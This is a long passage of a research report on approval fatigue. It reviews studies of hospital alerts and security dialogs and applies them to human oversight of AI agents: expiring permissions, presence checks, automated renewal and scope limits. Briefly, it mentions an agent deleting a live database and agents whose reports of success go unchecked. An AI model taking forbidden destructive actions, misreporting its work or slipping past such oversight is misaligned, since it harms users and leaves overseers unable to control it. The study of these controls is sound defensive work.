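The 31 uninformative prompts need a different remedy from the 80 cases of automatic approval. Asking less often might persuade some users to leave the prompts on, but it would not make a command such as "python3 setup.py" any clearer. In 83% of the reports that recorded when the affected user became aware of the harm, the user noticed it immediately. The true share is probably lower, because people who never notice a loss seldom report it. Still, many users who could not have predicted a command's effect from its text recognized the damage as soon as they saw it, though often too late to undo it. In 40% of the cases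 with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover the affected data or work.

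## Trials of designs meant to keep approval attentive

A better prompt should lead people to refuse more dangerous requests without refusing many more safe ones. Some trials count only refusals of dangerous requests, so a prompt that merely makes approval tiresome can score as well as one that makes people think.

### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

One way to reduce interruptions is to rank warnings by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals whose prescribing systems used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one hospital displayed its alerts differently according to severity. Over a year, clinicians complied with 29% of 31,876 alerts at that hospital and 10% of 39,474 at the other.

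At the hospital that ranked alerts by severity, clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts because the system blocked those orders. At the other hospital, they accepted 34%. These alerts made up only 0.2% of the total, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009). Nearly all of the overall difference in acceptance came from moderately severe alerts, which clinicians could override. They accepted 29% of these at the hospital with ranking and 10% at the other.

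A slide summarizing the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that ranking reduced alert fatigue by interrupting clinicians less often. That is plausible, but the study used past records from two hospitals that may also have differed in their staff, patients and software.

In January 2014, a hospital in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the five months before and after the change. The share of medication orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians then withdrew rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

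Fewer interruptions did not seem to make clinicians more attentive to the alerts that the hospital had left unchanged. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Only acceptance of interaction alerts rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the hospital had removed the milder ones, so those that remained may have been more often worth accepting.

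The quieter system may also have lost some useful warnings, because clinicians withdrew 2,884 orders after an alert, down from 3,249. But the cut in alerts may have been too small to restore attention, since about one order in six still set one off. The two periods also covered different seasons, which is a common weakness. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal influences.

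Ranking alerts by severity also depends on accurate severity labels. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". Combinations of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for about half the alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, so most overrides were probably reasonable.

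*"Shhh...be quiet!"* describes the largest experiment on reducing prompts, a randomized test of a less intrusive Chrome prompt for websites that ask to send notifications. In data from more than 40 million users, unnecessary actions on the prompts fell by up to 30%, while the share of requests that users granted changed by less than 5%. Software can therefore spare people many interruptions without much changing what they allow, but these results don't show that people considered the remaining requests more carefully.

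### A stop that clinicians could barely override

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania made one prompt much harder to dismiss. It appeared when a clinician tried to prescribe both warfarin and a common antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, it blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this "nearly hard stop" or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

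Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop, compared with 20 of 148 alerts (13.5%) in the other group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received necessary treatment late. Two had waited for warfarin and two for the antibiotic, and none came to harm.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so giving up on a necessary prescription also counted as a success. The four known delays were about one for every 28 desired responses, and other patients may have gone without a useful drug for a time without anyone reporting it.

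The trial is good evidence that an obstacle changes what people do, but it did not measure whether they thought harder. Some clinicians may have reconsidered the risk of bleeding, while others may have just chosen the easier option. In Herley's terms, the design made approving take more effort, so clinicians had reason to approve less often even if their judgment of the risk had not changed.

The review board at first refused to allow the study because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. Nobody had a good estimate of the harm from needless refusals until the researchers tried the alert on patients.

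An obstacle like this is also easier to impose in a hospital than on a developer's own computer. The clinicians had to use the hospital's prescribing system, but a developer who faced a form this inconvenient several times an hour could switch off the permission prompts, as many Claude Code users have done with prompts that are much less inconvenient.

### Making people handle the text

A designer can also make people interact with the important part of a message before they approve it. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues called such features attractors in *Your Attention Please* (2013). Their Swipe design required the user to move the cursor across the important words before the approval button would work. Their Type design required the user to type the words, with pasting disabled. Other designs made the user wait while an animation highlighted the words. Users could always refuse without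 doing any of these things.

In the first experiment, people recruited online evaluated three gaming websites. The third site, which the researchers secretly ran, appeared to need a software update, and 2,277 people reached the installation dialog. Half of the versions of the dialog named the publisher as Microsoft and half as "Miicr0s0ft". The table compares the ordinary dialog with three of the 11 alternatives, and its last column gives the likelihood ratio.

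| Dialog | Installed from genuine publisher | Installed from suspicious publisher | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 1.0 |
| Animated highlight with a five-second delay | 60% | 31% | 1.9 |
| Swipe | 56% | 36% | 1.5 |
| Type | 60% | 32% | 1.8 |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed software from suspicious publishers almost as often as from genuine ones. The best designs roughly halved suspicious installations while deterring few people from genuine ones. The improvement with Swipe alone was not statistically significant.

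Having to type the name made people read it, but some still installed the software. Of the 31 people who typed the suspicious name and installed the software, 23 could later pick the name from a list, compared with only nine of the 53 who installed it after seeing the ordinary dialog. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd spelling often said they felt safe because they mistakenly believed their antivirus software would protect them.

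The second experiment shows that an obstacle can reduce dangerous approvals without improving judgement. An online game asked 573 people for permission either to store a harmless website cookie or to read every file on the computer. Of those asked for access to their files, 51% granted it with the ordinary dialog and 19% with a ten-second delay. But the delay also cut approval of the harmless request from 57% to 24%, so most of the effect came from people refusing everything. These percentages are rough because the two groups with the delay had only 71 people in total.

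Neither experiment tested repetition, because each person saw one dialog. In a third experiment, participants dismissed as many identical-looking dialogs as they could in a few minutes. The highlighted text counted the dismissals until it changed to an instruction to click "no". Of the people who saw the ordinary dialog, 14% followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Bright yellow text on black did no better, at 15%, although it had worked well on people seeing it for the first time. When the design blocked approval until people had waited or acted, between 43% and 73% followed the instruction, and the rate was highest when they had to type.

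*Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who had seen only a few dialogs before the change, to measure how much attention people lost with repetition. Participants noticed the change less often after more repetitions with the ordinary dialog and with some of the attractors. The two designs that made people interact with the text remained effective after more repetitions.

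Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated this test with the original software and found Swipe less durable. The percentages below are the shares of people who followed the instruction at once.

| Design and study | After 1 dialog | After 3 dialogs | After 20 dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, replication | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, original | 58% | 58% | 55% |
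| Swipe, replication | 55% | 44% | 37% |

Swipe still did more than twice as well as the ordinary dialog after 20 repetitions, but its drop from 55% to 37% is too large to dismiss easily as chance. People also became much quicker at swiping, with a median time per dialog of 32 seconds for those new to the design and 4.7 seconds for those on their twentieth. A swipe is the same movement every time, so it could become a habit, like releasing a train's safety pedal. Typing is less likely to become automatic because the words can change, and people in the original study did not get faster at it with practice, though many found it annoying.

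By the twentieth dialog, Swipe took about 2.7 seconds longer than the ordinary version, which would add nine minutes a day for a developer who answers 200 prompts. Using Swipe only for risky commands would add less time and make the movement less likely to become automatic, but the software would have to identify which commands are risky.

### Giving people something to lose

Participants in these repetition tests had little to lose if they missed the change, so Busse and colleagues put money at stake in a second study. They asked 1,236 people to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". In two of the three payment groups, each correct acceptance earned 2.5 or 10 cents, up to 50 cents in total, and opening one unknown message lost participants everything they had earned so far.

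The 2.5-cent bonus reduced the share of unknown messages that people opened by 12 percentage points, and the 10-cent bonus reduced it by 14 points. So even a small stake made people more careful, which supports the view that people sometimes approve things unexamined because they choose not to make the effort. People who lost more money the first time were also slightly more careful afterwards (correlation 0.13).

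With the ordinary dialog, people who had first seen 20 harmless messages opened 16 percentage points more of the unknown messages than people who had first seen only one. Swipe eliminated nearly all of this increase. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to habituation, though, because the researchers also made unknown messages rarer for the people who had seen 20 harmless ones, and rarity alone could have made them miss more. Three of the 41 later messages were unknown for this group, compared with about half for the people who had started with one.

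### Planting test items

Very few bags at airports contain a weapon, and screeners tend to miss rare targets. To guard against this, X-ray equipment can insert an artificial image of a weapon into the picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the item was a test.

Planted items could help by making targets less rare and by giving screeners feedback on their mistakes. If an airport planted an item in one of every 50 bags, it would interrupt screeners often, but targets would still appear in just 2% of images. That is close to the 1% rate at which searchers in Wolfe and colleagues' study missed 30% of targets. So any large benefit would probably have to come from feedback, which may have helped the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues.

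The case for planting test items is stronger when the aim is to measure performance, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Testing a single reviewer this way takes much longer. If a developer answers 50 prompts a day and one in 200 is a test, a working year of 250 days produces about 62 tests. If the developer catches half of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 62%. The employer would also need to count needless refusals, because a reviewer can raise the catch rate by refusing more prompts.

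Planted items can also make reviewers take real dangers less seriously. If one request in 1,000 is really dangerous and one in 50 is a test, a reviewer will see 20 fake dangers for every real one. A reviewer who catches a really dangerous command may assume it is another test, refuse it and carry on instead of stopping the agent to investigate. Telling reviewers immediately which items were tests would prevent that mistake. But it would also teach those who approve a planted command that nothing bad happens, unless missing a test has its own consequence.

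Users may also start to distrust software that shows them fake commands as if an agent had proposed them. These tests could be fairer when an employer has told staff about them in advance, as long as nobody knows when they will come. The tests must also closely resemble real dangers, because reviewers who learn to recognize the fakes will score well without getting better at catching real ones.

### Pointing and calling

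Japanese railway workers point at a signal or instrument and say aloud what it shows. Pointing directs their eyes to the right place, and speaking gives them and any colleague who hears a chance to notice a mistake. Japanese railway researchers found that people doing a simple task pressed the wrong button less often when they pointed and spoke than when they did neither.

Choosing the right button is an easier test than deciding whether an unfamiliar command is dangerous. Swipe and Type are closer to that decision, and they resemble an on-screen version of pointing and calling. Swipe's decline in the replication suggests that a gesture can lose some of its effectiveness with practice. The spoken part of pointing and calling should stay effective longer if the words have to change with what the person sees, as they do in the best checklist replies.

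The method takes a few seconds per check and can feel awkward in front of other people. It is easier to enforce than silent attention because a supervisor can see whether a worker points, though not whether the worker has taken in what the signal shows.

### Choosing when to ask

Agents that carry out long tasks could ask for confirmation after every step or only at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses intermediate points at which to ask. They first watched eight people supervise AI agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually searched the record from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it repeated the work from there.

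The model estimates how long each possible interval between checks would take. In simplified form, the expected time that a check adds is

time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to explain the correction + time to redo the work)

The chance of an error grows with the interval between confirmations. If an agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, it has a 34% chance of completing eight steps without a mistake. Longer intervals require fewer confirmations, but one mistake can spoil more work. The program works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

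Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

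The model's schedule cut the time needed to deal with early errors by about 29% and errors in the middle by 2%, but late errors took 4.5% longer. Each check was 38% quicker than a check at the end, because people had fewer steps to review. The study did not have people confirm every step, so it did not measure how much time the schedule saves compared with doing so.

The model minimizes time, not the number of dangerous actions that get through. It also assumes that users always judge correctly, so after a user confirms a step, it treats everything up to that point as right and will not send anyone back to check, even if the user was wrong. In the preliminary study, however, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials, even though the researchers had asked them to look for errors.

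The model would schedule checks much less often when dangerous mistakes are rare. Suppose each of 12 steps takes ten seconds and is correct 99.9% of the time. The agent would make a mistake in only 1.2% of tasks, and repeating all 12 steps would take two minutes. An extra check could save at most about 1.4 seconds of repeated work on average, less than most people would need to look at the screen and decide. Skipping the check is sensible if the agent might put the wrong stapler in a shopping cart, but if it might delete a customer database, the check has to come before the action, however unlikely the mistake. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could weigh other costs besides time and require checks before high-stakes actions.

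The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A developer who confirms a hundred correct intervals in a row might start to approve them without checking them, even if a model has chosen the best moments to ask.

### How the remedies compare

The trials differ most in how long they lasted. Prescribing alerts were studied over months of real work, while designs that make people interact with the text were tested over only a few minutes of repetition. In the table, "one session" means participants had no follow-up test on a later day.

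| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Strength of evidence | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer or ranked prompts | Learned distrust, habituation, fatigue | Good for reducing interruptions; weak for closer reading of the prompts that remain | One year of hospital records |
| A stop that is hard to override | Habit; approval that costs too little effort | Strong for fewer approvals, from a randomized trial; no evidence of better judgement | Six months |
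| Swiping over or typing the key words | Habituation, habit | Moderate; several online experiments, but Swipe weakened in a replication | One session |
| Money at stake | Too little reason to read | Moderate; one large online experiment | One session |
| Changing the prompt's appearance | Habituation | Moderate; one field experiment, with support from brain scans and eye tracking | Three weeks |
| Planted test items | Rarity of real dangers, lack of feedback | Good for measuring catch rates; weak for improving them | One session |
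| Pointing and calling | Habit, looking without seeing | Weak for approval decisions | One session, for its on-screen counterparts |
| Replies that state a value | Habit | Weak; based on cockpit observations and accident reports | No trial |
| Number matching | Habit, approval of the wrong request | Strong reasoning against blind approval, but not against deception | No trial |
| Checks timed by a model | Fatigue from too many checks | Moderate for saving time; no evidence on dangerous actions | One session of 15 minutes |

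## What renewed authorization of AI agents could guarantee

No design tested so far got everyone to read a request before approving it, so anyone who relies on renewed authorization needs to know what it still guarantees when a person answers by reflex.

### Three schemes

Under the strictest scheme, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. A looser scheme gives the agent a permission that expires after a set time, such as an hour, unless somebody renews it. Until then, the agent can act without asking. A presence check pauses the agent when its user leaves and doesn't require the user to decide anything.

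OpenAI built a presence check into ChatGPT agent, which could use websites on its user's behalf. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "watch mode" that switched on in sensitive places, such as a signed-in email or bank account. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the agent paused. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now lists the product as no longer available. Another OpenAI page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, describes a successor that can keep working after the user leaves the conversation or closes the computer. The successor pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Users no longer have to watch, but they depend more on the software pausing at the right moments.

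| Scheme | If the user has gone | If the user answers by reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The agent stops at the next action that needs approval | Harmful actions go ahead as soon as the agent proposes them |
| Permission that expires | The agent stops when the current period ends | A misbehaving agent gets another full period |
| Presence check | The agent pauses once the software registers the absence | The agent continues while the user seems active, whether or not they are watching |

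All three schemes stop an abandoned agent, even if its user never read the requests, but some stop it sooner than others. Suppose an agent acts every ten seconds and its user goes home at a random moment. With hourly permission, the agent continues for half an hour on average, or about 180 actions, and for an hour at most. If the user had to approve each action, the agent would stop almost at once.

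Renewing authorization by reflex does not stop a misbehaving agent. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing the problem at each hourly renewal, and the chances are independent, the agent will run until the 20th renewal on average. It would probably run longer, because someone who has overlooked a problem once is likely to overlook it again. The agent could also do serious harm between renewals, since deleting a database takes seconds.

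Requiring approval before each action lets the user refuse before any damage is done, but even a careful user can't refuse an action that the agent takes without requesting approval. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to request confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In OpenAI's tests it did so 91% of the time, which the company considered an underestimate, and at least 99.9% of the time before payments, important messages and changes to document permissions. If software outside the model blocked every payment until the user confirmed it, the user's chance to refuse a payment would no longer depend on the model requesting confirmation.

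Expiry also has to work without the agent's cooperation. In guidance accompanying the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and the agent cannot tamper with. South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, that when agents start other agents, there are no clear ways to narrow the authority passed down the chain. If a second agent holds its own permission, it could keep running after the first agent's permission expires.

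Stopping an agent can also cause harm, for example if it has paid only half of a company's staff. Bengio and colleagues therefore want operators to be able to slow or pause an agent as well as shut it down, and to reverse what it has already done. Operators can undo an edit to a file, but not an email that somebody has read.

### Thirty seconds an hour

Renewing a time-limited permission costs little when a person supervises only a few agents. Someone with ten agents who spends 30 seconds an hour on each gives up five minutes. For a large operator, the number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is

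number of agents × time per renewal ÷ time between renewals

If a company ran 30,000 agents at once and each needed 30 seconds of review every hour, the company would need 250 people renewing permissions without a break, day and night. If each person worked 40 hours a week, it would have to employ at least 1,050 people.

The reviewers would learn very little in that time. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour, so a 30-second review of an hour's work allows a twelfth of a second per action. A five-minute review would still allow less than a second per action, and the company would need 2,500 people reviewing at once. If each agent instead had one 30-second review a day, about ten people reviewing at once would be enough, but each renewal would cover 8,640 actions and an abandoned agent could run for up to 24 hours.

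### Automating the renewal

A company that cannot spare 250 reviewers could have software renew the permissions instead. Fail-closed renewal gives it a strong reason to do so, because a missed renewal stops useful work at once, while a careless one usually does no harm. As companies run more agents for longer, missed renewals disrupt more work, and a short script can prevent them all. But the script would also renew the permissions of abandoned agents. The scheme would then no longer guarantee that an abandoned agent stops, which was the only guarantee that held even when people approved renewals by reflex.

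Ordinary software already commonly renews permissions without asking the user. A program that uses an online service for someone often holds an access token, a digital pass that expires after a short time. South notes that long tasks may outlast the token, so the program needs a secure way to refresh it. Automatic renewal makes sense if the expiry is meant to limit the use of a stolen token, but it means that a permission can expire every hour without anyone deciding whether to renew it.

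People have found other ways to avoid repeated approval. Many Claude Code users have written rules that skip prompts or have switched off the checks, and some drivers bought devices to nudge the steering wheel for them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They warn that "always allow" buttons and approvals for a whole session steadily widen what an agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again.

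This evidence is indirect, because those people were avoiding frequent interruptions, and an hourly renewal might bother them less. It also matters who controls the equipment, since a company that writes its own agent software can change it at any time, while a train driver cannot easily replace the safety pedal with a script. Someone outside the team that runs the agents, such as a regulator or a separate safety department, would therefore need to enforce a rule that a person must renew each permission.

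Automated renewal can still give some protection against misbehavior, unlike a reflexive click, if the software renews a permission only while the agent stays within its budget and its work passes certain tests. But the software could keep renewing the permission of an agent its operator has forgotten, unless a person must also renew it occasionally, perhaps once a day.

### Fewer decisions and firmer limits

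An operator can also reduce the temptation to automate by asking people to make fewer but more important decisions. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents build and run scientific computations on shared computers. An agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

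In one case, an agent repaired a program for reconstructing images of a black hole and resubmitted it. The resubmission started 55 jobs with one decision instead of 55. In the case studies, these controls worked as designed, but Thareja and colleagues did not measure how carefully users examined what they approved.

If only one agent in 1,000 needed a decision in a given hour, the company with 30,000 agents would face 30 decisions. At ten minutes each, they would take five hours of review instead of 250. Choosing the right 30 is difficult because people never see the dangers that the selection misses. Singapore's guidance on AI agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, lists four occasions for asking for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and boundaries that the user has defined. Software can easily recognize a payment over $500, but unusual behavior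 is much harder to define.

Limits on scope and spending hold even when people approve renewals carelessly. An agent whose hourly authorization lets it spend $50 can waste at most $50 before the next renewal. But if each renewal refills the budget, ten reflexive renewals let it spend another $500, so a limit for the whole task gives a firmer guarantee. Limits on access also hold regardless of how carefully people review renewals. Wang and colleagues describe a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which they trace to a configuration that let the agent change live data during development work. If the agent had been unable to reach that data, nobody would have needed to spot the dangerous command.

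Strict limits also make agents less useful. South notes that granting permissions in advance to a flexible agent conflicts with least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. The user may not know at the start which files the agent will need. Strict limits also don't prevent all damage, since an agent that can edit only one folder can still ruin every file in it.

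### Asking when something changes

Renewing authorization at fixed intervals resembles the train device that drowsy people learned to answer in rhythm. An operator could instead require renewal when the agent wants to contact a new recipient, open a different folder or exceed its expected cost. The reviewer would then have a specific change to consider, and prompts would arrive less predictably. Watching for changes also matters because, according to Bengio and colleagues, an agent that keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when people approved it.

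Pegasus AI Studio checks for one such change. It flags a step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times longer than usual. The developers added the check after a step that normally took seconds occupied a computer for 40 minutes while the page showed no failure. A rule like this can catch a sudden change, but an agent that drifts gradually may never cross the threshold. Requiring renewal at set intervals is still useful as a backstop, because an abandoned agent may do nothing unusual.

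The reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring the agent independently instead of relying on its reports. Pegasus AI Studio describes a computation using records from the software that schedules and runs it, so a user can check an agent's claim that a job succeeded. The green check marks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display were not based on independent evidence of this kind.

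### Approving a consequence

Even an accurate description of the next action may leave out what makes it harmful. Suppose a user allows an agent to send summary totals to an auditor, but not individual invoices. The agent copies invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user has to know where the contents came from to see the problem.

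Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt for this problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. It repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states the combined result, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The researchers tested the design on 80 volunteers in four groups, each with a different prompt. Every participant judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's rules. The second-to-last column gives the likelihood ratio.

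| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Likelihood ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 | 33.2 s |

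Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. When the same facts were presented in the new arrangement, participants approved ten fewer unsafe requests out of 120, but this could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The new design did not help when a violation depended on several linked steps, where participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the new prompt.

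The sessions lasted about 20 minutes and half of the requests were unsafe, so the study cannot show how people would respond to the prompt after months of harmless requests. Each decision also took 17 seconds longer than with a short description. A developer who answered 200 prompts a day would spend almost an hour more on them, so the design suits a few important decisions better than routine ones.

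The prompt also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test without people, this software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. It treats missing evidence as unknown instead of safe, and Hossain and colleagues set it to block both violations and unknowns. For one agent, this blocking cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% without anyone reading a prompt.

A clear prompt offers little protection if a different action runs after the user approves. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and the approval covers exactly what the agent then does. They tested their design with simulated reviewers and language models and report no data from people, so its effect on human judgement is unknown.

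When a system ties each approval to one specific action, the agent cannot use that approval for another, even if the person clicked without paying attention. An hourly renewal cannot give this guarantee because it covers actions the agent has not yet chosen. It can only hold the agent to limits, such as a list of folders or a maximum cost.

Payments are well suited to this kind of approval because a few details describe most of what a payment does. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a wallet that shows the merchant, items, total and card before an agent pays. The user then authorizes the purchase with a biometric check, such as a face or fingerprint scan. The scan is good evidence that the right person approved the purchase, but that person may not have read the total.

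### What people do when a model decides

An automatic reviewer would spare people most of these decisions. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent products in April 2026 and found none that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Anthropic has since made its automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because their instructions leave out some relevant information. A user who asks an agent to "fix this bug" has not said whether they would mind a change to a live database, and a better model cannot work that out if they have never mentioned it.

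People therefore still have to set the policy. A rule that the agent may read only files in one project leaves little to interpret, and software can enforce it on every action. The user can write it before work starts, instead of deciding under pressure at the 200th prompt. But users may not foresee every rule they need, and models cannot yet fill all the gaps. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a model generated only about 71% of the necessary safety rules.

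People can also audit a sample of the actions that the reviewer allowed. An auditor can spend several minutes on each action because no agent is waiting, but an audit comes too late to prevent harm. Finding rare mistakes also requires a large sample. If one allowed action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. At two minutes per action, auditing that many would take 100 hours. The operator would also need planted test items to measure how many dangerous actions the auditors catch.

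The same arithmetic applies to proposals to give agents more freedom as they prove reliable, which Bengio and colleagues call graduated autonomy. A hundred successful actions are weak evidence against a failure that happens once in 1,000. Thareja and colleagues have not let agents perform any class of state-changing action entirely without confirmation. They plan to use records of failed computations, and of whether the agent's suggestions fixed them, to learn which actions succeed without correction. They had not collected any user feedback for this when they described the system.

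Finally, someone must be able to revoke an agent's permission. Unlike expiry, revocation works only if a person notices a problem and acts, so the two are useful together. People may move towards noticing problems and stepping in as they gain experience. Anthropic's usage data, which Bengio and colleagues cite, suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may have learned where to direct their attention, or there may be more to interrupt when agents work with fewer checks.

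### Law and expert guidance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control, disregard or reverse its output, and decide not to use it. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so many coding agents and personal assistants may fall outside it. It does not yet apply even to high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

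These powers matter most for revoking permission. They do not ensure that anyone notices when to use them, and a person with a working stop button can still approve everything by reflex. To find out whether oversight works, a regulator would need evidence of what overseers catch as well as a description of the controls.

The Singapore Consensus deals with repeated approval more directly. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, which followed a meeting in Singapore that May. In its companion guidance, Bengio and colleagues conclude that people cannot approve every action once agents take on long, complex tasks. They recommend asking people to decide at points chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, reviewing actions in batches, and using other AI systems to help. They also note that AI companies have identified approval fatigue as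 a weakness.

This agreement among experts is not independent evidence that the recommended approach works. The guidance draws heavily on what AI companies report about their own products, and its contributors include employees of several companies that sell agents and would benefit from interrupting customers less. Bengio and colleagues themselves call for research on how oversight changes and which safeguards remain effective once people use agents in practice.
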